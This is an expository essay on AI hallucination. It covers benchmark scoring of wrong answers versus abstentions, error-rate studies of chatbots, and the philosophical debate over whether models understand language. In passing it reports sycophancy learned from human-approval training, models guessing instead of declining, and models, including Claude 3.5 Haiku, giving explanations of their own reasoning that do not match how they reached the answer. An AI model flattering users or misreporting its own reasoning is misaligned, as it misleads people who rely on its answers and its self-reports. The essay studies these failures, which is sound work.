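| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 |

Earlier versions of the American SAT penalized wrong answers, as have several Indian entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues add that a model, like an exam candidate, should be able to see the penalty. One model can then do well at every penalty level by adjusting how often it abstains. If the penalty is hidden, the best model for a test with a heavy penalty will score poorly on a lenient one, and developers will argue about which test is fair.

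In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 to see how the choice of scoring affects a developer's incentives. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer going by accuracy would have left it out. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for errors, the safeguard raised every model's score.

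This shows that accuracy gives developers a reason to reject such a safeguard, but not that they have rejected one for that reason. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released it even though it left most of SimpleQA unanswered. The experiment also found that with a stated penalty of 3 or 9 for wrong answers and no safeguard, all four models scored below zero. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but each would have done better by never answering. Stating the penalty is evidently not enough when a model overestimates its chance of being right, so developers would probably have to train models on questions with stated penalties as well as test them on such questions.

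### Training on human approval

Developers shape an assistant through benchmarks and also by training it on people's rankings of its replies. According to *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* (2026), this training makes models helpful but also induces sycophancy, a systematic tendency to agree with users rather than contradict them. The risk is greatest when researchers present their own interpretation and ask for criticism. The model tends to agree, which makes them more confident in that interpretation.

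A model may answer a neutral question correctly but change its answer when the user signals a belief, which makes this error different from guessing. "What is the deadline for a bereavement refund?" and "I can still claim the bereavement fare after I travel, right?" are about the same policy, but the second encourages the model to agree. A benchmark made up only of neutral questions would not detect this error, however heavily it penalized wrong answers.

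Training on human approval could reward confidence in a similar way. Someone ranking two replies about an obscure rule often can't tell which is right, and may prefer the one that sounds researched. The evidence for this is more indirect. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The base model's confidence matched its accuracy well, but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that adjusts a model according to rewards. The charts cover one model from 2023 and do not separate human approval from other rewards, so they can't show that raters' preference for confident prose caused the decline.

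However, Kalai and colleagues note that training on human feedback has reduced some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can recognise many of these, which may be why the training works on them. It should work less well for a refund deadline that the rater has never heard of.

### How a model settles on answering or abstaining

Better incentives will achieve little if a model has no internal sign that it can't answer a question. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues looked for such a sign in ten small open models from five families in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026). They used 1,000 items from each of three test sets, which mix ordinary questions with unanswerable ones: questions nobody knows the answer to, questions about passages that lack the needed information, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed.

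Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible opening a score. Nguyen and colleagues took the score of the top opening for an answer, such as "According to", and subtracted the score of the top opening for an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive difference means that the model is leaning towards an answer. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the difference matched whether the model then answered or abstained.

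Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the models leaned more strongly towards answering the answerable one about 81% of the time. Yet on average they still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

To find which parts of a model produce the lean, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component. They then trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, once under pressure to open and once under pressure to close. The gates that resisted this pressure marked the components that mattered, typically about 5% of the total. Components that push towards answering tended to be in earlier layers, while those that push towards abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the lean that had built up. Strengthening the answering components enough nearly eliminated needless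 abstentions, but models still answered many unanswerable questions after the researchers strengthened the abstaining components a thousandfold.

Removing the components that promote answering made the models answer more often, which complicates this picture of two opposing forces. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components also help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

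The researchers put this finding to use by training a small separate program to read the relevant components and decide whether the model should answer. It was right 81% of the time, against 69% for the models' own tendency to answer or abstain, and it cut needless abstentions from 32% to 13%. So the models contained useful information about their own limits that they failed to use. That fits the claim that post-training leaves models too ready to answer, but the study did not compare models before and after post-training, so it doesn't show where the imbalance came from. It also covers only questions that have no answer, so it doesn't show whether the same components are involved when a model gives a wrong answer to a question that has one, such as a refund deadline.

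### Does the theory fit real models?

The singleton result grew out of an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, spell out its assumptions. The framework counts a statement as true if the source of the training text could produce it, and as a hallucination otherwise. It also assumes that the model writes without being asked anything and that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, Das and Srivastava prove that a model that produces anything outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more data alone will not prevent this.

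The 2025 and 2026 papers add questions and the option of saying "I don't know", but their singleton result still treats each answer as random and unrelated to the others. This assumption suits birthdays but is much less suitable for entry rules, since someone who knows what French and Italian travellers need for Puerto Rico can make a good guess about Spanish travellers. When facts are related, a model can be right about things it never read, so the singleton rate overstates how often it must fail. The theory works better for arbitrary facts, and Kalai and colleagues cite an experimental study by Miao and Kearns that largely confirms the predicted relationship.

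More seriously, many errors concern facts the model has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model might say where Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet failed to recall 25–33% of them without writing out intermediate steps. With those steps, models recalled 40–65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly.

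For these facts, errors usually came from the model failing to retrieve what it had stored. The standard for "known" is strict, because the model must answer all four questions correctly. Developers also make sure to include text like Wikipedia in training, whereas a small airline's refund policy or a local court's filing rule is much more likely to be missing. The singleton argument may therefore matter more where organisations deploy chatbots than it does for facts from Wikipedia.

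The singleton argument also fits invented references badly, as Kalai and colleagues concede. Article titles usually appear in several places because authors publicise their work, yet models have been notorious for making references up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That is plausible, but it means the singleton formula does not cover one of the best-known kinds of hallucination.

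Many chatbots can now search the web for facts missing from their training. The argument about grading still applies to them, because a search may not find a clear answer, and a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" then still rewards a guess.

### Would anyone change the grading?

The proposal depends on many organisations acting together, as Maginative's *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI* pointed out. If a developer makes its model more cautious but the leaderboards don't change, the model will fall in the rankings. Separate tests for hallucination exist but have had little influence, so Kalai and colleagues want the penalties added to the benchmarks that people already follow.

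Scoring has started to change. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 used a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident. Developers also do not have to wait for leaderboards to do the same. OpenAI, where three of the four authors did this work, decides for itself what its training rewards and which models it releases.

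It is also unclear how much good behaviour on such a test would carry over to ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could learn to abstain when a question states a penalty for wrong answers and keep guessing when it doesn't. Someone asking a chatbot about a bereavement fare won't state a penalty, so whoever deploys the chatbot has to set the threshold.

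## How often are current systems wrong, and do they say when they do not know?

One prominent benchmark deducts a point for every wrong answer, so deployers can use it to look for a chatbot that declines to answer when it would be wrong. In its late 2026 results, models answered many more questions correctly than a year earlier, and a few now declined most of the questions they couldn't answer, but the models with the most correct answers still tended to guess.

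### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience is a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version. A program wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and the team used leading models' answers to make sure the set was hard enough. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models have no search tool or documents, and their instructions are to answer only if confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

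A separate model marks each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. For the coal coke question, "24.8" is right, "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced this with version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy or were already public, adds new ones and corrects faulty ones. Scores fell by two points on average. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and each model answers each one once.

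The benchmark reports three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly, which includes the partly right answers and the refusals.
- The net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, per 100 questions.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either answers wrongly or declines, but it is easily mistaken for the share of all replies that are wrong. If a model gets 100 questions, answers 68 correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines 12, its hallucination rate is 20/(20 + 12), or 62.5%, yet only 20% of its replies are wrong. Confusing the two would overstate this model's errors threefold. The article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*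 made this mistake. It defined the rate as wrong answers out of all answers, then reported a model with 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, which would add up to 142% under that definition.

### The most accurate models are not the most cautious

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page in early November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate and Gemini 4 Carbon the best net score. Table entries with "about", "under" or a range are calculated from the published figures.

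| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | 46 | about 22 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | 11% | 54 | about 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | under 50% | 4% | 46 or less | 2 to 4 |

Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives roughly nine more right answers than Carbon and seventeen more wrong ones. A researcher who checks every answer anyway might accept that tradeoff, but a benefits office probably shouldn't.

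*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 17 November 2026) ranked two newer models highest on accuracy, with Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Astra's hallucination rate was 59%, so it too usually guessed when it didn't know.

A model can also set an accuracy record without becoming more reliable. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 on the older questions in September, its accuracy was 67.2%, the highest so far, compared with 65.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5. But its hallucination rate was also higher, at 72.6% compared with 63.6%. That works out to 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so the net score did not change.

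A low hallucination rate can mislead too, because a system can achieve one by declining to answer. In a September snapshot, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A program that declined every question would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they first tested.

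Scores were low in November 2025, when the best accuracy was 39% and only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro, released soon afterwards, took first place with a hallucination rate of 88%, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported. A year later, two of Google's models had rates of 4% and 11%. The questions changed in between, but the new version moved most scores only slightly, so it can't account for a drop this large. Developers can evidently build models that decline to answer far more often.

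The benchmark doesn't measure how much these models' restraint depends on the instruction to answer only if confident, so their behavior without that instruction is less clear.

### Longer conversations, with sources

AA-Omniscience tests short answers from memory, but people often ask for explanations, follow up on them, and use products that search the web. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models from late 2025 in conditions closer to this kind of use.

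The test used 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After each reply, another language model played the user and asked a follow-up question, for three rounds in all. The tested model had to cite sources for its factual claims. An automatic judge then picked claims from the replies, fetched the full text of the cited sources, including PDFs, and checked whether each source existed and supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. For programming, the judge looked instead for invented packages and functions, and a reply with even one counted as a hallucination.

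The table gives hallucination rates in percent for the two models that the researchers ran both with and without web search.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
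| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average error rate, although the model did slightly worse with search on programming. Search did not improve GPT-5.2-thinking's results on legal questions.

On the research questions, GPT-5.2-thinking cited a missing or incorrect source for 28.1% of its claims without search and 6.4% with it. But even with search, 51.6% of its claims went beyond what the cited source supported. This error is harder for a reader to catch than an invented reference, because the link leads to a real paper on the right subject, and the reader would have to read it to discover that the claim isn't there.

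These rates count a true statement with the wrong source as a failure, so they do not mean that 30% or 60% of what the models wrote was false. The judge is also imperfect. On a sample of about 120 claims, it agreed with two human annotators 87.9% of the time about whether the source supported the claim, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Small differences between models may therefore reflect judging errors, but the effect of search is mostly far too large for such errors to explain.

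Outside programming, errors became more common as conversations went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply reappeared later, apparently because the model treats its earlier text as established fact. In programming, errors became less common because follow-up questions tended to narrow to a single function or bug.

Fan and colleagues also tested when models decline to answer, using questions about artworks and papers the researchers had invented and about real but obscure ones. Models were more likely to decline the invented items, and struggled more with the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that an obscure item has left some trace in the training data, enough to prompt a guess, while an invented one has left none. If so, a deployer learns little from seeing a chatbot decline a question about a policy that doesn't exist. Questions about something real but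 obscure, such as a small airline's refund rule, are more dangerous.

### Everyday questions about public life

Both benchmarks use deliberately difficult questions. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions about life in the UK to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions it chose ranged from simple matters of fact to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Its staff scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

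The charity Full Fact published the results in October 2026 as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. On many questions the chatbots were reliable and accurate, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive topics. However, they sometimes presented an outdated policy or figure as current, and several stated a rule that applies in one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations. In a handful of cases a chatbot gave clearly inconsistent answers, and one failed to give a coherent answer.

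Asking each question every day is a good idea because a deployer who asks it only once in a trial can't see this kind of inconsistency. But ten weeks of answers to only 22 questions provide good evidence of how consistent the chatbots are and little evidence of how often they get other questions about public services wrong.

The error about the four nations would not show up in AA-Omniscience, because its designers removed ambiguous questions and put all the necessary context into the rest. But a person in Scotland who asks about a benefit may not mention where they live because they don't know that the rule depends on it.

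The best-known figures on AI answers to news questions come from 2025. Tech.co's *Study* reported that early that year the BBC found significant issues in about half of the answers it examined. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study* noted that the research would have benefited from independent reviewers and a comparison with how often people make similar mistakes.

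A larger study with the European Broadcasting Union followed, covering 22 public broadcasters, 18 countries and 14 languages. Journalists assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to the newsletter Popular Information, about 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, and 31% had serious problems with sourcing. Gemini had sourcing issues in 72% of its responses. The German broadcaster DW, which took part, reported major factual errors in 20% of answers.

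The headline of TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* used the 45% figure for how often chatbots get the news wrong, but that figure could include accurate answers with a missing source. The 20% figure is closer to what most readers would understand by "wrong". The broadcasters had a stake in the result because they were judging how other companies' products handled their journalism. All these numbers describe products from 2025, so they are better used as a baseline than as an estimate for today's chatbots.

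### Why the numbers differ so much

Each of these studies divides a different kind of failure by a different total:

| Study | What counts as a failure | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | A wrong short answer | Questions not answered correctly |
| HalluHard, except programming | A claim that its cited source does not support, or whose source is missing or incorrect | Claims checked |
| HalluHard, programming | A reply with at least one invented package or function | All replies |
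| BBC and European Broadcasting Union | A significant issue with accuracy, sourcing, context or the line between opinion and fact | All answers |

The choice of questions matters at least as much. Test designers discard questions that every model gets right because they don't help compare models, so a score on the remaining questions is weak evidence of how often a model is wrong in ordinary use. Fan and colleagues note that, without web search, models in the GPT-5 family had a hallucination rate of about 1% on LongFact, an older test built on well-documented subjects. GPT-5's rate on HalluHard was 71.8%.

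Error rates also depend on where a model gets its information. Google DeepMind (2025) uses separate FACTS tests to score answers based on memory, web search, supplied documents and images. Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the search test and 35% fewer on the memory test, so improvement on one test does not show how much a model has improved on another.

Language models can do much better when they are given good documents. In Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, models judged political claims. The best set-up scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the models received relevant summaries of PolitiFact fact-checks, and 0.27 without them. Those summaries probably often came close to stating the answer. A company whose policies are scattered over contradictory web pages would probably gain less.

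### From a benchmark to a particular service

AA-Omniscience's two main numbers do combine into the one that a deployer cares about:

share of replies that are wrong = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Accuracy depends on what people ask. The next table is based on the hallucination rates of Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, and on the assumption that each model could answer the same share of a service's questions.

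| Questions the model answers correctly | Wrong replies per 1,000 at a 69% hallucination rate | At 11% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7 | 1 |
| 90% | 69 | 11 |
| 60% | 276 | 44 |

The same model gives forty times as many wrong replies in the hardest of these services as in the easiest. This figure assumes that the model's tendency to guess stays the same, which it may not. Jackson and colleagues warn against assuming that their classification of models as more or less reliable holds in other settings or for questions of different difficulty. Models can also fail at whole professional tasks, such as producing a legal document, in ways that short test questions can't reveal.

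An average can also hide the worst answers. The Open Data Institute tested models on questions about British government services and found that the quality of answers varied widely, with a "long tail" of poor answers from every model. The models also became less accurate when the researchers gave them example answers, a common way to get a chatbot to answer in a preferred style. A deployer who adds a few sample answers to make replies shorter and more consistent could therefore make them less accurate, and a test run without those samples would not reveal the problem.

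## Do these systems understand what they say, and does it matter?

An error rate measures how a model did on the questions it was asked. To guess how it will do on other questions, people tend to ask whether it understands the subject, as they would about a new employee. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), researchers remain deeply divided on whether language models understand language at all. Some hold that models can't. Others find real understanding in places, mixed with gaps that no person would have. Still others point to what models have done, which since November 2026 includes helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

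### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the best-known argument that language models understand nothing. They distinguish form, the words themselves, from meaning, the link between the words and what a speaker uses them to communicate. For them, understanding a message is working out what the speaker intended. They claim that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning, however much text it gets.

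In their story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at statistics, and in time it learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit what came before. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are. But it has noticed that these words appear in the same places as "mango" and "nail", and that B usually praised such messages, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!" A is satisfied. Finally, a bear attacks, and A, who has only a few sticks, begs for help making a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to send, and A would have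 discovered the deception if she had survived the attack.

A had been supplying the meaning all along. Nothing in the messages connects the word "coconut" to coconuts, and more messages of the same kind would not change that. Bender and Koller make the same point with a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub but never shown what a program does when it runs. They argue that such a model could not be expected to run a program correctly.

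The argument contains two claims. One is about what the word "understanding" requires, and no behaviour could refute it. The other is a prediction that the octopus will give itself away once the conversation turns to something new and practical. In 2019 Bender and Koller sent the bear message to GPT-2, an early language model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot would give sensible advice. Bender and Koller could fairly answer that people have written a great deal about bears, but then a proper test needs a problem that nobody has solved in writing.

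The argument is also limited to systems trained only to predict text, a narrower scope than people often suppose. Bender and Koller accept that pictures, or code paired with its results, could teach a model some meaning, and many current products have learned from such material.

Some philosophers think that even text can convey more about the world than the octopus story allows. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses the idea that a model could represent things if the relations among its internal states mirror the relations among those things, as a map mirrors a city. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) gives an example. Researchers trained a small model only on Manhattan taxi rides, written as strings of directions. It did badly when they forced detours on it, and some of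 its routes implied streets that couldn't exist, so they concluded that it was very far from having the true street map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later recovered a faithful map from the model's internal states. They traced the errors to a different part of the model, which repeatedly failed to track the taxi's position.

Bender and Koller could reply that the model still can't point to Broadway. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) traces this kind of disagreement to the logician Gottlob Frege, who distinguished a word's reference, the thing it stands for, from its sense, roughly the way it presents that thing. Models trained on text lack meaning if meaning is only reference, but they may have some if sense counts too. For a passenger, it would be enough that the model had an accurate map and used it reliably.

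### Seven differences between people and models

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make a broader case against machine understanding. They divide human judgement into seven stages and compare each with a language model's processing.

| Difference | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social experience | Start from text |
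| Parsing | Make sense of a situation | Cut text into tokens |
| Experience | Draw on remembered events, learned concepts and an intuitive grasp of objects and minds | Draw on statistical associations |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason about causes and what would happen if things were different | Rely on surface correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can hold back | Must always produce an output |
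| Value | Have something at stake in a judgement | Predict the next token, with nothing at stake |

They argue that these differences produce epistemia, the illusion of knowledge that plausible answers can give. They think the illusion persists even when the answers are accurate, and that larger models don't remove it.

The rows on motivation and value are hard to dispute. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, had no stake in whether Jake Moffatt got his refund. The row on metacognition is much weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that models "lack metacognition entirely", but models can output "I don't know", and some now do so for most of the questions they can't answer. Nguyen and colleagues found that small models contain information about their own limits, though they often fail to use it.

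Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment that is also evidence against the row on causality. Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances. By tracing its internal activity, the researchers found that the symptoms had activated a representation of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't mention. When they suppressed that representation, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits its second-choice diagnosis. This shows that the model reached its answer through a diagnosis rather than going straight from one set of words to another, though Queloz and Beckmann point out that one case doesn't show the model can be trusted on other diseases.

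### The criticism of "epistemia"

Quattrociocchi and colleagues illustrate the first difference by saying that a model reading a transcript may take "say that again and see what happens" as neutral because it can't hear the speaker's voice. But a person reading the same transcript can't hear it either.

In *Beyond Epistemia*, Cabitza and Colombo (2026) object to this kind of comparison in general. They accept the warning about plausible answers, but argue that the comparison counts a person's body, colleagues, records and institutions while leaving out the search tools, instructions, users and reviewers that surround a model in practice. People also reason badly on their own, and much of the reliability credited to them comes from written records, replication and criticism by others. Cabitza and Colombo think a full account of how a model picks its next word would not reveal whether its answer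 is sound, just as an account of how a pen moves would not reveal whether the legal argument written with it is sound.

They would therefore judge the whole practice, from the prompt to the person responsible for the consequences. They compare two doctors who use the same model. One consults it as a general chatbot. The other uses it inside a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, keeps them visibly separate from the model's summary, and shows where sources conflict. The second doctor must also verify and countersign each claim before it enters the patient's record. The model's understanding is the same in both cases, but the second arrangement is far safer.

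*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes two medical trials. In the first, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only two points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance, although GPT-4 alone beat the conventional group by 16 points. A later trial used the same cases, but the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately before the AI combined the two assessments. Doctors then reached 82–85% accuracy, compared with 75% with conventional resources.

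Cabitza and Colombo's criticism works better for hospitals than for customer service. When a chatbot answers the public, nobody signs off on its answers, so the customer gets something close to the isolated model that Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe. Cabitza and Colombo also assume that a doctor who signs off on an answer has checked it.

### Defining a concept and failing to use it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that can state a rule can also apply it and check their own answers, as people usually can.

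Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work because people misunderstand things in a limited number of regular ways. A student who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions can show whether a student understands the concept. If models go wrong in ways that people don't, they can pass the same exam without understanding the concept. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

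"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models' definitions were right 94.2% of the time. When they had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. They were also wrong about 28% of the time when asked whether something was an example of the concept. The researchers published this last rate as 55% because they doubled it so that pure guessing would score 100%.

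In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then tried to rhyme "out" with "soft" when completing a poem. When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered no. The researchers also had each model judge examples it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but o3-mini, a model trained to reason in steps, did so less than 2% of the time.

The study had no human comparison group. It argues from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes. That is convincing for rhymes, but less so for deciding whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias, which someone who can define the bias might easily get wrong. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are no guide to current ones. The method still applies, because a deployer who tested one of those models by asking it to explain concepts would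 have seen it answer correctly 94% of the time and expected far too much.

Models can also succeed at a task while explaining it wrongly. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested models on compiler optimisation and on tuning the settings of a learning algorithm. Where the causes of success were mostly hidden, the models' actions tended to work while their explanations were wrong, a gap of 31 percentage points. Where the causes were easier to observe, the explanations tended to be right while the actions failed, a gap of 30 points. The combined swing of 61 points is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 33 to 91, and it rests on two kinds of task. The explanations were equally coherent in both, so a reader could not have predicted the kind of failure from the prose.

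### The polyphonic account

Queloz and Beckmann think "Potemkin" is the wrong name for what happened with the rhyme. GPT-4o could explain the scheme and spot the error, so there was something behind the façade. They suggest that whatever was there failed to control what the model wrote.

Queloz and Beckmann compare a language model to a jury that works in relays. Each morning a new panel reads the notes left by earlier panels, adds its own and goes home. Some jurors are experts, and others count how often a name comes up. No one sees the whole case, but the jury must give a single verdict at the end. In a model, the panels are its layers, and the notes are the internal state that each layer reads and adds to. Many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each word, which Queloz and Beckmann call polyphony.

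When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one mechanism estimated that the answer was near 92, while another computed the last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school, which is a correct method but not the one it had used.

On their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its answer comes from "sound circuitry", meaning internal machinery that reflects how the subject works, is correctly activated by the case, and controls the output. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks understanding. The machinery may exist but stay inactive, start from a garbled version of the problem, as in the taxi model, or be overridden by a cruder mechanism. The model may also have had too little room to work the problem out. In one study of models balancing brackets, researchers raised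 accuracy from about zero to nearly 100% by amplifying the reliable mechanisms.

A right answer doesn't prove that a system understands what it says. One model reliably sorted film reviews into positive and negative, but it based its answers partly on the actors' names. Replacing an actor's name with one that usually appeared in negative reviews often reversed the result.

This account explains the mixed evidence better than a simple yes or no, though much of its support comes from small or older models. Calling sound circuitry "understanding" is also a choice, and Bender and Koller could accept the results of every experiment without using the word.

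### What the mathematical results show

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

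In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of thinking. If a person had produced such a proof, nobody would ask whether she understood number theory.

Word-matching alone can't explain the proof, because no text contained it and a step that only looked plausible would have failed the check. Alpöge's and the checker's contributions both matter, but a checker can only reject bad steps, and something still has to propose good ones. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim that the way models combine information "lacks any genuine reasoning" is now very hard to defend.

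The octopus argument is easier to defend. A Lean proof is correct if its symbols follow the rules, so mathematics is where mastery of form should go furthest, and it requires no experience of physical objects. Bender and Koller can't rely entirely on this defense, because they count abstract worlds among the things language is about. Their better answer is that a system that can run a checker and see the result has more than form to learn from. That answer saves the argument, but only by conceding that it doesn't apply to such systems.

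The proof is much weaker evidence of competence in other subjects. One brilliant performance suggests general competence in a person because people's abilities tend to occur together, but Mancoridis and colleagues found that this assumption fails for language models. In the same month as the proof, Claude Fable 5.1 still guessed at most of the hard factual questions it couldn't answer. Lin notes that pairing a model with an automatic evaluator works best when explicit criteria can settle whether an answer is good. An airline has no program that can check its chatbot's refund advice the way Lean checks a proof.

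People could rely on the proof without deciding whether Claude understood prime numbers. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true, but not yet why. On the day of the announcement, Yates pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026) that human experts still had to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean was the right one.

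### Does a deployer need to know?

Most deployers can't check every answer so completely. One response is to measure reliability instead of understanding. Lin advises asking which tasks a system performs reliably, rather than whether it has a mind, and describing it by what it can do. Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, also sets aside the question of understanding and treats a model's reading of a text as a proposal for an accountable person to judge. Measuring reliability has practical appeal because people can agree on an error rate even if they never agree about the octopus.

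Queloz and Beckmann reply that a track record isn't enough for a new case. Suppose a doctor asks a model about a puzzling patient. The model's record on similar patients would help, but which patients count as similar depends on what disease this one has, which the doctor is trying to find out. She needs to know whether the model's answer depends on the causes of the disease or on the usual wording of case reports. She could ask about "pattern-matching that tracks the structure of the domain" instead of "understanding", but she would be asking the same question.

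Every test relies on a guess about which other cases it covers. An airline makes such a guess when it tests its chatbot on bereavement fares and then lets it answer questions about medical refunds. Calling that guess a judgement about whether the chatbot understands doesn't make it any better. The best evidence of whether the guess is right would come from tracing the model's internal mechanisms, but a company that rents a model usually can't do that.

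In that situation Queloz and Beckmann suggest testing behaviour in ways that go beyond counting right answers, and Lin likewise recommends checking whether performance survives small changes. For Air Canada's rule that customers can't claim a bereavement fare after they have travelled, such tests might look like this:

| Test | Example | A good result |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the rule as well as state it | Ask for the rule, then ask whether a particular customer qualifies | The two answers agree |
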